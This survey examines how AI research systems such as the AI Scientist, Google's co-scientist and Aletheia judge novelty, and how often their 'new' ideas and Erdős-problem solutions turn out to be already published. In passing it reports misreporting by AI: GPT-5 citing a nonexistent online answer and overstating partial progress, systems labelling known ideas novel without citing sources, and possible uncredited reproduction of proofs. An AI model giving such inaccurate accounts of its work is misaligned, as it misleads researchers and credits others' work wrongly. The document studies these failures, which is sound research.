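Automated research systems have approved some ideas as new that people later traced to earlier papers. These cases are closer to ordinary use than tests with planted copies, because nobody chose the earlier paper in advance or made sure that the system could find it. But they are discovered only when somebody looks for a source, so they are better evidence of how a check fails than of how often it fails.

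### The AI Scientist's novelty check

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, described a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that proposes ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the papers. It checks each idea before running any experiments:

1. A language model receives the idea's title and a short outline of the experiment, with instructions to be a "harsh critic for novelty".
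2. The model writes a query for Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine.
3. It reads the top ten results, including their abstracts, and either gives a verdict or writes another query. It has at most ten rounds.
4. It calls the idea "not novel" if it has found a paper that overlaps significantly, and "novel" if it has found none after "sufficient searching". The system discards ideas that are not novel, along with any that have no verdict after ten rounds.

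The model decides how much searching is enough, so it can approve an idea after a single poor query. Its instructions also say that a query works best if the model can recall a paper's exact title or authors. Such a query helps it confirm a paper it remembers, but not find one it has never seen.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the system with GPT-4o on the problem of making recommender systems use less energy. They supplied two seed ideas and the system generated ten more. It labelled all twelve novel, although at least four were already known:

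- **Micro-batching**, which trains a model on small groups of examples at a time.
- **Adaptive learning rates**, which change the size of the training steps as training goes on.
- **Hybrid matrix factorization**, a known type of recommendation method.
- **E-fold cross-validation**, which tests a model on different parts of the data and adjusts the number of parts to save energy.

Beel and colleagues knew that e-fold cross-validation, one of the seed ideas, wasn't new. Earlier papers used that exact name, and Semantic Scholar listed them, but the system wrote a paper on the idea that cited none of them. Unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain this failure to recognize earlier work, though it could for Hokkanen's "Valise". Either the model never searched for the name, or it found the papers and dismissed them.

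The other cases are less clear. Beel and colleagues accept that some of the ideas may have been new within recommender systems, even if the techniques were known elsewhere. A patent examiner would usually treat that as a question of obviousness. The system had also rejected some ideas in their earlier tests. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a fixed collection of papers, the same check later rejected about half of a set of supposedly new ideas, so its strictness seems to depend heavily on the model and papers it uses.

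### What the second version changed

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) moved the literature search earlier, so the model can query Semantic Scholar while it is still forming an idea and change direction if it finds a close match. The model also no longer starts from a human-written code template, which had kept the first version's ideas close to existing code.

But the second version does not judge novelty separately. Liu and colleagues, who built ClaimNov, say that this version uses its search results to write an account of related work, and that a person chooses which idea to run. The search also sorts results by citations, which probably makes recent or obscure papers harder to find.

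Liu and colleagues added a verdict to the second version's prompt to test it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The second version rejected 362 of the 380 disguised papers, slightly fewer than the first, and 39% of the supposedly new ideas, compared with about half for the first. However, with the originals removed from the collection, it rejected 117 of the disguised papers, while the first version rejected 91. Moving the search earlier may have other benefits, but these results don't show a clear improvement in judgement.

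### Experts told to look for a source

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 researchers in natural language processing to look for earlier work behind 50 machine-written documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of these, all proposals on topics the experts knew well, using Si, Yang and Hashimoto's system and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other 14 were ten papers by the AI Scientist and four proposals from Si, Yang and Hashimoto, all of which the developers had chosen to publish as examples.

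The experts had instructions to assume that each proposal was probably "some rephrased version of existing research" and to try to find the original. The instructions included two worked examples and advice to focus on the proposed method. Only papers available by April 2024, when Claude's training data ended, counted as sources.

Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the authors of the source papers about every document that an expert had given a 4 or 5, and adjusted the score if the authors disagreed:

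| Score | Meaning | Documents | Checked by the source's authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Method matches one or two earlier papers part by part | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | Much of the method mixes two or three earlier papers | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Decent similarity but no exact match | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely new | 2 | 0 |

Twelve documents, or 24%, had a score of 4 or 5 that the source's authors supported. The figure rises to 36% with the claims that Gupta and Pruthi couldn't confirm because they couldn't reach the authors. That is probably too high, because the authors who replied rejected a third of the claims. The six checked documents with scores of 2 or 3 must have started with a 4 or 5.

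The 24% is also uncertain because it comes from only 50 documents, which gives a 95% interval of about 14% to 37%. The experts chose which three of five proposals to examine on each topic, and may have picked the ones that looked most familiar. Seven of the 36 new proposals they examined had a confirmed score of 4 or 5. If none of the 24 proposals they passed over had a source, the rate would be 7 in 60, or 12%. On the other hand, the experts had limited time and could have missed sources. Five of the developers' own 14 examples had a confirmed 4 or 5, so they did no better than the new proposals.

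Gupta and Pruthi call these cases plagiarism. Their evidence shows that the documents resembled earlier papers, but not that the model took the ideas from them. Whether it did matters for assigning blame, but doesn't affect whether the ideas were new.

### Matching a machine-written paper to its source

One of the AI Scientist's published examples was a paper on DualDiff, a method for diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. An expert gave it a 5 and traced it to *Switch Diffusion Transformer*, a paper by Park and colleagues from March 2024. Park and colleagues agreed. Gupta and Pruthi's account matches the parts as follows:

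| Part of DualDiff | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Combines the outputs of two diffusion models | *Switch Diffusion Transformer* combines several diffusion paths |
| A gating mechanism sets how much each model contributes | *Switch Diffusion Transformer* has the same mechanism |
| A "diversity loss" uses distances between pairs | *Switch Diffusion Transformer* has a closely analogous "diffusion prior loss", also using distances between pairs |
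| One model handles lower-resolution data and the other higher-resolution data | *Matryoshka Diffusion Models*, a different paper, trains jointly at several resolutions |

The AI Scientist also searches for papers to cite after writing most of a draft. It had up to 20 rounds of searching, but the finished paper didn't cite *Switch Diffusion Transformer*.

A score of 5 is a looser standard than anticipation in patent law, which requires a single document to disclose the whole invention. The two losses are analogous but not identical, and the use of two resolutions comes from a second paper, so a patent examiner might call DualDiff obvious but could not easily call it anticipated. Some of Gupta and Pruthi's other cases may also be new in this narrow sense, particularly those with a score of 4, which by definition draw on two or three papers.

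### Automatic detectors

The documents that scored 5 had already passed the generating systems' own checks. Si, Yang and Hashimoto's check collects up to 100 papers, selects the ten most similar and has Claude compare each with the proposal. It removed only about 1% of proposals. In Liu and colleagues' later test, a version of this check rejected nearly all of the supposedly new ideas. A developer could get almost any rejection rate from this procedure without learning whether the ideas were new.

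Gupta and Pruthi also tried two outside tools on the documents with confirmed scores of 4 or 5. OpenScholar, a research assistant that searches 45 million papers, suggested four or five related papers for each document, but included the source paper only once. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, never found the source paper. It looks for matching text, so it was poorly suited to documents that described the same method in different words.

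A larger test helps explain where automatic checks fail. GPT-4o disguised 480 published papers as new proposals, and two models tried to detect the copying:

| What the model had | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| The proposal and a Semantic Scholar search | 68.5% | 51.3% |
| Only the proposal | 32.7% | 1.3% |

Gupta and Pruthi conclude that finding the source was harder than recognising it. The drop in the second row supports this, although they allowed only half as many search rounds as Si, Yang and Hashimoto's check did. Because every proposal was a copy, the percentages don't measure how often new ideas would be wrongly judged old.

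### Why reviewers reached a different answer

In a 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, researchers reviewed human and machine-written ideas without knowing which were which, and rated the machine-written ideas as significantly more novel. But Gupta and Pruthi's experts later gave confirmed scores of 4 and 5 to two of the four proposals published as examples from the study.

The proposal that scored 5, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", was a method for estimating how confident a language model is. An expert traced it to *Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues, who confirmed the match. The proposal used the term "resonance graph" for what the paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix". According to Gupta and Pruthi, the reviewers in the 2024 study had not noticed the connection.

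A reviewer who rates an idea mostly compares it with what they remember. If new terminology hides a familiar method, the idea may seem original and earn a high score. An expert looking for a source has a reason to translate the terms, search again and read the closest papers. They also have to name a paper, which other people can check. But someone told to expect copying may mistake a loose resemblance for it, as the source authors' corrections suggest. Experts searching for copying are therefore less likely than reviewers giving ratings to call an old idea new, but more likely to call a new idea old.

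A small number of missed sources can have a large effect on average scores. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, followed up 43 of the ideas from the 2024 study. Reviewers had originally given the machine-written ones an average novelty score of 5.78 out of 10, compared with 4.91 for the human ones. Suppose that 24% of the machine-written ideas had sources that the reviewers missed, and should have received a 2 instead of an average score. The machine average would become

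$$5.78 - 0.24\,(5.78 - 2) \approx 4.87$$

which is slightly below the human average. This assumes that none of the human ideas had missed sources, and nobody has tested that. Gupta and Pruthi gave their experts only machine-written documents. Their study is good evidence that a high novelty rating can be wrong, but not that machines repeat earlier work more often than people do.

### After researchers carried out the ideas

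In the follow-up, Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each to carry out. Of these ideas, 24 were machine-written and 19 were human. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote short papers about it. They could change details of the experiments but not the core method. A new group of 58 reviewers assessed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

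| Average novelty score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Machine-written ideas | 5.78 | 4.73 |

The machine-written ideas lost their lead, and the remaining difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The scores don't show that the second group of reviewers had recognised earlier work. Machine-written ideas fell even further on excitement (by 1.76 points) and effectiveness (by 1.88), so disappointing results may have made the reviewers less generous about novelty too. A finished paper might also make a familiar method easier to recognise, but these reviewers were rating the work rather than searching for its source.

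### The co-scientist and the phage tails

The best-known dispute outside machine learning is about Google's AI co-scientist, which uses several language models to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London gave it a question about bacteria that they had already answered in unpublished work.

The researchers wanted to know how the same stretches of DNA, called cf-PICIs, had reached many species of bacteria. A cf-PICI spreads between bacteria by using parts of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. It can make a virus's head but not the tail it needs to enter a new cell. The researchers' experiments showed that cf-PICIs take tails from a variety of phages, which lets them enter a wider range of bacteria. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* reports that the co-scientist's top-ranked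 hypothesis was the same.

This hypothesis was probably new to the public. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the team had withheld its results because of a pending patent, so the system couldn't have read them. The co-scientist also suggested four other explanations. Penadés is quoted in the online discussion *sparks of original thought* as saying that all four made sense, and that his team had never considered one of them and was now working on it.

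People in the same discussion objected that the system had been close to the answer from the start. They cited a New Scientist article about a 2023 paper that the team had published and given to the system. The paper described how these elements steal phage tails to spread. Penadés told the magazine that "everything was already published, but in different bits". Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, told Horizons that she wasn't surprised that an AI could combine existing information to create new knowledge, and called Google's study "more of a showcase paper".

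The two accounts are mostly compatible, because one describes the hypothesis more generally than the other. The 2023 paper had already reported that cf-PICIs take phage tails, but the researchers then thought they could take them only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that cf-PICIs could also pick up tails floating outside the cell. The 2023 paper therefore contained the general idea, but apparently not the explanation of how cf-PICIs reach so many species.

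It is harder to say whether the last step was obvious. The team took years to reach it, so it probably wasn't obvious to them. But New Scientist suggested that the co-scientist may have succeeded because it overlooked the supposed limitation in the earlier work that had held the researchers back.

The case is also weak evidence of how well the co-scientist checks novelty, because the researchers chose a question whose answer they knew to be unpublished. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, the system first discards hypotheses that the model recognises as known, without searching the literature. It later compares the rest with papers from the web or from a collection the scientist provides. The quality of these checks matters more now that Google DeepMind (2026) has made the system available to individual researchers.

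### Newer systems

Nobody appears to have repeated Gupta and Pruthi's search with the systems of late 2026. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) had six experts rate plans from newer, multi-step systems. Average novelty ranged from 3.2 out of 5 in chemistry and biotechnology to 4.0 in AI and climate research. The study argues that such systems can reduce plagiarism, but its experts rated the plans without a systematic search for sources, a weakness it shares with the 2024 reviews. It leaves direct plagiarism checks to future work.

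*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a competition in which teams built systems to retrieve the sources of machine-generated plagiarism.

The closest thing to a replication is the small manual check by Liu and colleagues, which found earlier work for 38% of the supposedly new ideas it covered. That figure isn't directly comparable with Gupta and Pruthi's 24%, because nobody asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed.

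## Erdős problems that turned out to be solved already

Experts are less likely to disagree about whether a mathematical problem has already been solved than about whether a machine-written method repeats an earlier one, because a published theorem usually either answers the question or doesn't. The best-documented cases involve problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who published or wrote to colleagues about thousands of them before his death in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected more than a thousand on a website that marks each one as open or solved. Since late 2025, people have run language models on hundreds of those marked open, and several apparent breakthroughs turned out to repeat work that was years or decades old.

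### What "open" means on the website

Erdős wrote more than a thousand papers, and nobody had gathered his problems in one place before Bloom, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). The solutions are scattered too. Some people solved a problem without knowing that Erdős had posed it, and others gave their papers titles that are little help in a search. The solution to problem 490, for example, is in a 1976 paper called "On a problem of P. Erdős". Searching for the problem numbers from Bloom's website doesn't help with older papers, because the numbers are only a few years old.

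Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, explain that "open" roughly means at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. Like any "new" verdict based on an unsuccessful search, this label can be wrong because the search missed something. Between January 2024 and August 2025, before most of the AI work, Bloom changed 111 problems from open to solved. For some of these, people had only rediscovered or verified an old proof.

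### GPT-5's search in October 2025

Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* traces the first large AI search to an evening in October 2025, when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's site. Given only a screenshot of the page for problem 339, GPT-5 Pro found a published solution on the first attempt. The problem comes from a 100-page paper that has been cited about 700 times, so checking every later paper by hand would have taken a very long time.

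Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then asked GPT-5 about every problem on the site marked as open. They gave it a link or screenshot and told it to look for a solution or partial progress despite the "open" label. GPT-5 also filtered the answers before the two mathematicians checked them. It found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial progress on ten more. Sawhney and Sellke saw no case in which it invented a reference for a solution, though it sometimes overstated partial progress.

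An OpenAI executive announced the results in a way that many people read as a claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems itself. A correction followed, because other people had already published all ten solutions. The mistaken version overstated the mathematical ability GPT-5 had shown, but the search was still impressive.

Problem 515 shows why. It concerns a function $f$ that is differentiable everywhere on the complex plane and is not a polynomial. Erdős asked whether there is always a path to infinity along which the integral of $|f(z)|^{-\lambda}$ is finite for every $\lambda > 0$. The integral is the most distinctive part of the question, but it is hard to type into a search engine. GPT-5 found the answer in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. The paper is about a broader class of functions, called subharmonic, and it studies integrals of $e^{-F(z)}$ where $F$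 belongs to that class. The function $\lambda \log |f(z)|$ does belong to it, and setting $F(z) = \lambda \log |f(z)|$ gives

$$e^{-F(z)} = |f(z)|^{-\lambda}$$

which is exactly what Erdős wanted to integrate. One detail still needed checking. The logarithm goes to minus infinity wherever $f$ is zero, and some definitions of "subharmonic" might not allow that. GPT-5 pointed to the passages that made the paper's definition clear, and later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27.

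Other solutions were hidden in different ways. The answer to problem 1043 is a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated. For problem 750, GPT-5 found partial progress that also required a small step of reasoning. Erdős wanted a graph that needs infinitely many colours, but in which any $m$ points include nearly $m/2$ with no links between them. The earlier paper shows that at least $(1-\varepsilon)m$ of the points can be split into two groups with no links inside either group. The larger group must then contain at least

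$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)m}{2} > \left(\frac{1}{2} - \varepsilon\right)m$$

points. GPT-5 made this step without being asked. A search for matching words could have found the paper at best, and a reader would still have had to notice that it was relevant.

These cases are strong evidence that a model can find forgotten work that specialists have missed. They don't show how much of this work the model misses, because nobody knew how many of the problems listed as open had published solutions.

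### Google DeepMind's study of 700 problems

Two months later, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on the 700 problems then marked as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that Aletheia's own checker passed 212 of its answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a version of the question Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one. Erdős's questions are more exact than most research ideas, but some contain mistakes or terms with more than one accepted meaning.

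That left 13 problems:

| What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|
| Solved the problem, with no earlier solution found | 652, 1051 |
| Solved part of the problem, with no earlier solution found | 654, 1040 |
| Worked out a solution that people later found in earlier work | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Identified a published solution itself | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

The number of seemingly new solutions kept falling as people found earlier ones in the literature, and none of the reductions came from an error in the mathematics. The number was once as high as nine, and the team first published it as five, with eight solutions already in the literature. By 5 February 2026 somebody had found an earlier solution to problem 935, which left four seemingly new solutions and nine already in the literature. Feng and colleagues found searching for earlier solutions harder and slower than checking the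 proofs, and they describe their count as an upper bound on the number of new solutions. Four of the eight solutions that Aletheia worked out for itself have turned out not to be new.

The study also gives a rough upper limit on the recall of GPT-5's search. Problems 333, 591, 705 and 992 were almost certainly on the site in October, since GPT-5 had found solutions to problems with higher numbers. GPT-5 didn't report the published solutions to any of the four. It therefore found at most 10 of 14 solved problems, or 71%, and its recall is lower if other published solutions remain undiscovered.

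Feng and colleagues think the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. A remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, but its authors seem not to have known that they were answering Erdős. Feng and colleagues also find it plausible that people had worked out even the four remaining solutions years ago and never thought them worth publishing.

### Correct proofs of old results

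On Christmas morning 2025, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. Barreto believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved alone and no human had solved before. Within hours, another user pointed to a 1977 paper by Erdős and Donald Newman. The paper is older than the question, so Erdős had apparently asked something that followed from his own theorem. Google DeepMind's Aletheia had identified the paper earlier that month, but the company hadn't yet published its results.

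Problem 397 took longer to trace. It asks whether only finitely many products of central binomial coefficients are equal to one another, when all the numbers involved are different. The central binomial coefficient $\binom{2m}{m}$ is the number of ways to choose $m$ things from $2m$. Aletheia found that there are infinitely many such equalities, one for every whole number $k \geq 3$. The first is

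$$\binom{6}{3}\binom{8}{4}\binom{100}{50} = \binom{4}{2}\binom{12}{6}\binom{98}{49}$$

GPT-5.2 Pro, used together with Harmonic's system Aristotle, which writes computer-checkable proofs in the language Lean, later found the same solution. Somebody noticed only afterwards that the problem was essentially a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. One person in an online discussion of the test had called it "too easy".

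Lean can check that every step of a proof is valid, but not whether someone had already proved the result. Searching Lean's library can't rule out an earlier proof, because the library contains only a tiny part of the research literature. Correctness and novelty are easy to confuse, because when a difficult proof passes a strict test, the whole announcement seems more credible, including the claim that the result is new.

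### Problem 728

Barreto and Price had better luck with problem 728. By 4 January 2026 they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve it, and Aristotle then produced a Lean proof. The problem asks how far $a + b$ can exceed $n$ if $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$ and neither $a$ nor $b$ is too close to $n$. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, explains the answer in ordinary mathematical language. For any constants $0 < C_1 < C_2$, there are infinitely many examples in which

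$$C_1 \log n < a + b - n < C_2 \log n$$

Members of the website's forum then looked for earlier solutions. A user called KoishiChan, who had also posted the correction for problem 333, searched the literature, and the mathematician Terence Tao found further related papers. Nobody found a solution to the whole problem.

They did find earlier work that came close. The new proof shows that $\binom{m+k}{k}$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$ for suitable $m$, with $k$ about a constant times $\log m$. Erdős had set a related problem in a Swiss journal. The published solutions show that, when the constant is small enough, the product $(m+1)(m+2)\cdots(m+k)$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$ for almost all $m$. That product is $k!$ times $\binom{m+k}{k}$, so $\binom{m+k}{k}$ also divides $\binom{2m}{m}$, and the old solutions already imply the new result for small constants. The new proof covers constants of any size.

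The method was familiar too. Carl Pomerance had used a similar argument, based on counting the carries when a number is added to itself, to show that $m+k$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$ for almost all $m$ when $k$ is fixed. After the new proof appeared, he extended this work and reached similar results. Barreto has stressed that GPT-5.2 Pro's argument closely follows earlier human ones. So the full result seems to be new, but it might well count as obvious by the standard patent examiners use.

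### Repeating a proof without naming its source

A model that produces an old solution may have worked it out, or it may have absorbed the solution in training and reproduced it without credit. Feng and colleagues call the second possibility "subconscious plagiarism". They searched the record of Aletheia's reasoning to check that it hadn't copied the four rediscovered solutions directly, but that record can't show what the model learned in training.

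They consider problem 1089 a very likely case. In its reasoning, Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper that contains the answer, but it mentioned that paper's sequel many times. Problem 397 is also suspicious, because a model's training data could easily include online discussions of contest questions.

Bubeck and colleagues describe another case, unrelated to Erdős. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 for the smallest number of checks needed by an error-correcting code built from a network of $n$ points. GPT-5 first answered that it was about $n$, citing an online answer that didn't exist. When challenged, it gave an elegant proof that at least $n/2$ checks, rounded down, are necessary. Guruswami and Gopalan then found a code that needs no more than that. They thought they had settled a question they had wondered about for years, but then learned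 that Noga Alon had published the same answer nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof as GPT-5's.

An identical proof is good but not conclusive evidence of copying, because a short problem may have one natural proof that different people would find independently. Models can also derive results they haven't seen. In another experiment, Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on optimization, which proved a result for step sizes up to $1/L$, where $L$ measures how sharply the function being minimized can bend. The model extended this to $1.5/L$. The paper's second version had already reached the best possible value, $1.75/L$, by a different argument. If GPT-5 Pro had been repeating the second version, it would presumably have given the better value.

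Guruswami and Gopalan's experience also suggests using a separate conversation to ask a model what is already known about a problem. After they had learned of Alon's paper, they started a new conversation with GPT-5 Pro and asked only whether it knew anything about the question. It gave the correct answer and cited Alon's theorem. This was a single attempt with a differently worded question, so it doesn't show how often the approach works. Still, a model working on a proof may not mention a source that it could find if asked, and a separate search takes very little effort compared with months of unnecessary work.

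A search can't settle disputes over unpublished ideas. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had made advances on ten open problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their unpublished work. If those ideas had never been public, they were not prior art and the results could still be new, but the researchers might deserve some credit.

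### How many AI solutions were matched later

Tao set up a public wiki to record AI work on the Erdős problems. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, counted its entries in September 2026, by which time its editors had stopped updating it. The data run to 30 June. Three of its categories cover results in which human involvement was not significant:

| Comparable earlier literature | Different problems | Entries |
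|---|---|---|
| None found | 57 | 61 |
| Found after the AI result | 24 | 25 |
| Known before the AI result | 37 | 38 |

The first column of figures counts each problem once within a category, while the second counts every row in the wiki, so a problem with two AI results adds two entries. Among the results with no comparable literature known at the start, the share that people later matched to earlier work is

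$$\frac{24}{57 + 24} = \frac{24}{81} \approx 30\%$$

or 25 of 86 entries, which is 29%.

This is not the rate at which models wrongly call old results new. The wiki doesn't record whether a model gave any verdict on novelty, and in many cases a person probably made the claim. It also doesn't count the problems people tried without reporting a result. Its entries include partial, incorrect and unverified solutions, and one problem can appear in more than one category, so there may be fewer than 81 different problems. "Comparable" literature may also contain a different proof. For example, Feng and colleagues note that the AI solution to problem 281 differs from the one already published.

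The share also depends on which categories are counted. Adding the 37 problems whose literature was known beforehand would lower the share matched to literature later to 24 of 118, or 20%. But the share with any comparable literature, whenever people found it, would be 61 of 118, or 52%.

The 30% figure could still change. It would rise if someone found an earlier solution to any of the 57 unmatched problems, and five such discoveries would bring it to 36%. It would fall if a supposed match turned out to be a different result. People took only hours to find the source for problem 333 but much longer for some others, and solutions from June 2026 had hardly any time to be matched before the wiki's data ended.

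### More solutions and less checking

In January 2026, Bloom's site listed 1,179 problems, 483 (41%) of them solved. By early August, it listed 565 as solved and 652 as open, raising the solved share to 46%. The increase of 82 overstates the number of new solutions, because the site also marks a problem as solved when somebody finds an old answer.

Few other collections of problems get this much attention from volunteers. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026 whose authors disclosed substantive use of AI, and found 717 records of named open problems. A language model labelled 510 of them as fully resolved based on the authors' own descriptions, without checking the mathematics or looking for earlier solutions. Nobody knows how many of the 510 would still appear new after the kind of search that the Erdős forum did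 for problem 728.

Some problems need that search less than others. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 of the 652 open problems, mostly ones that mathematicians have studied for decades. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and four other models solved none. The test relies on the assumption that no published solution exists for a model to repeat. That assumption would be risky for an obscure problem, as the 2012 contest question showed, but it is much safer for a famous one. For example, many specialists had written papers on Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026, and they would very probably have recognised an earlier solution.

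## How confident can a model be that nobody has done something

Most ideas get less attention from specialists than the unit distance conjecture. For these, a careful answer to "has anyone done this?" would include a probability, such as an 80% chance that the idea is new. A reader can rely on that number only if about 80% of the ideas that receive it are new.

### Measuring calibration

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the ideas turn out to be new. Suppose a judge assesses ten ideas, four of which are new. It gives five ideas a 90% chance of being new, and three of those (60%) are. It gives the other five a 30% chance, and one of those (20%) is.

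Let $p_i$ be the probability that the judge gives to idea $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the idea is new and 0 if it isn't. The Brier score is the average squared error. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups similar forecasts into bins and compares each bin's average forecast, $\bar p_b$, with the share of its ideas that were new, $\bar y_b$:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\right|$$

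Here $N$ is the number of ideas and $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$. Zero is a perfect score on both measures. For this judge,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{3(0.1)^2+2(0.9)^2+1(0.7)^2+4(0.3)^2}{10} = 0.25$$

$$\text{ECE} = 0.5\,|0.9-0.6| + 0.5\,|0.3-0.2| = 0.20$$

The table compares it with two other judges of the same ten ideas. A probability above 50% counts as a verdict of "new".

| Probabilities given | Correct verdicts | Brier score | ECE |
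|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to one group, 30% to the other | 7 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 60% to one group, 20% to the other | 7 of 10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 40% to every idea | 6 of 10 | 0.24 | 0 |

The top two judges give identical verdicts, so counting correct answers does not distinguish them, but a researcher who trusted the 90% figure would be wrong four times as often as expected. The judge that always gives 40% is perfectly calibrated but does not help a researcher choose between ideas. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the same point about constant forecasts in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, and warn that ECE depends on how the forecasts are binned, which can change which method scores best.

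No benchmark of novelty or prior-art search seems to report either measure. Schopf and Färber, Wang and colleagues, and Sternlicht and colleagues use others, such as accuracy, recall and F1. Schopf and colleagues call models "miscalibrated", but they mean that a model's score doesn't fit its own written reasons. An agent's 87% agreement with examiners' decisions therefore doesn't justify 87% confidence in a particular judgment.

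### What an empty search is worth

A search that finds nothing should raise confidence that an idea is new, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let $q$ be the chance that the idea is new before anyone searches, and $s$ the chance that the search would find the earlier work if it existed. Assume for now that the search never raises a false alarm, so a new idea always produces an empty result. An old idea produces one with probability $1-s$. The chance that the idea is new after an empty search is then

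$$P(\text{new} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{q}{q+(1-q)(1-s)}$$

| Chance new before the search ($q$) | Chance of finding existing work ($s$) | Chance new after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 66% |
| 50% | 90% | 91% |
| 10% | 90% | 53% |

The agent with the best search recall in PatEx-Bench reached 49%, so if it searched and found nothing, even odds that an idea hasn't been done would rise to about two to one.

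In the bottom row, 100 of every 1,000 ideas are new. The search finds earlier work for 810 of the 900 old ideas. It finds nothing for the other 190 ideas, and only 100 of those are new. So when most ideas from a source are old, an idea can be almost as likely to be old as new even after a very good search finds nothing. For an empty search to give 95% confidence that an idea is new, $s$ has to be about 95% if half the ideas from that source are new, and about 99.4% if only 10% are.

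A benchmark's average recall is only a rough stand-in for $s$, the chance of finding enough to show that the idea is old. Suppose a search has an independent 49% chance of finding each relevant document. If any one of three documents would be enough, the search would succeed 87% of the time. If two particular documents were both needed, it would succeed only 24% of the time.

An agent can also find a document but fail to recognise its relevance. The agent with 49% search recall relied on only 32% of the examiners' documents in its final report. With $s$ at 32%, an empty report would raise the probability that nobody has done the idea from 50% to just 60%.

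An average can also hide large differences between ideas. If $s$ were 90% for ideas with standard vocabulary and 8% for ideas with unusual vocabulary, an equal mix would average 49%. After an empty search, the chance of novelty would be 91% for the first kind of idea and 52% for the second.

The assumption of no false alarms is reasonable when a person reads whatever the search returns and dismisses the poor matches. It fails for many automatic checks. If a check wrongly rejects a share $f$ of new ideas, an idea that passes is new with probability

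$$\frac{q(1-f)}{q(1-f)+(1-q)(1-s)}$$

Liu and colleagues, who built ClaimNov, turned the originality rating in an idea generator called ResearchAgent into a pass-or-fail check. It rejected 338 of 380 papers disguised as proposals, but also 98.5% of the 400 supposedly new ideas. If an idea had a 50% chance of being new beforehand, passing the check would lower that chance to 12%. This result depends heavily on which ideas stand in for new ones. When Liu and colleagues removed the original papers from the collection, the check passed 120 of the 380 disguised proposals. Using those 380 as the new ideas raises the 12% to 74%.

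### Estimating what a search misses

One way to estimate $s$ is to test the search on ideas that have a known precedent. The tester hides the precedents among other documents, searches in the usual way and counts how many the search finds. If it finds 16 of 20, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 58% to 92%. If the odds were even before the search, finding nothing would raise the chance that the idea is new to 83%, or to anywhere from 71% to 93% given the small sample.

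The hidden precedents have to resemble the ones a real search would face. If an idea has even odds of being new before the check and $s$ is 97%, as ClaimNov's results with disguised papers suggest, passing the check raises its chance of being new to about 97%. If $s$ is 1 in 26, as ClaimNov's results with naturally repeated ideas suggest, passing raises that chance to only 51%.

A model may also recognise a precedent from its training, which makes $s$ look higher than it is for unfamiliar work. Liu and colleagues avoided this by disguising papers that appeared after their judge's training ended. They point out that each new generation of models needs a new test built from later papers.

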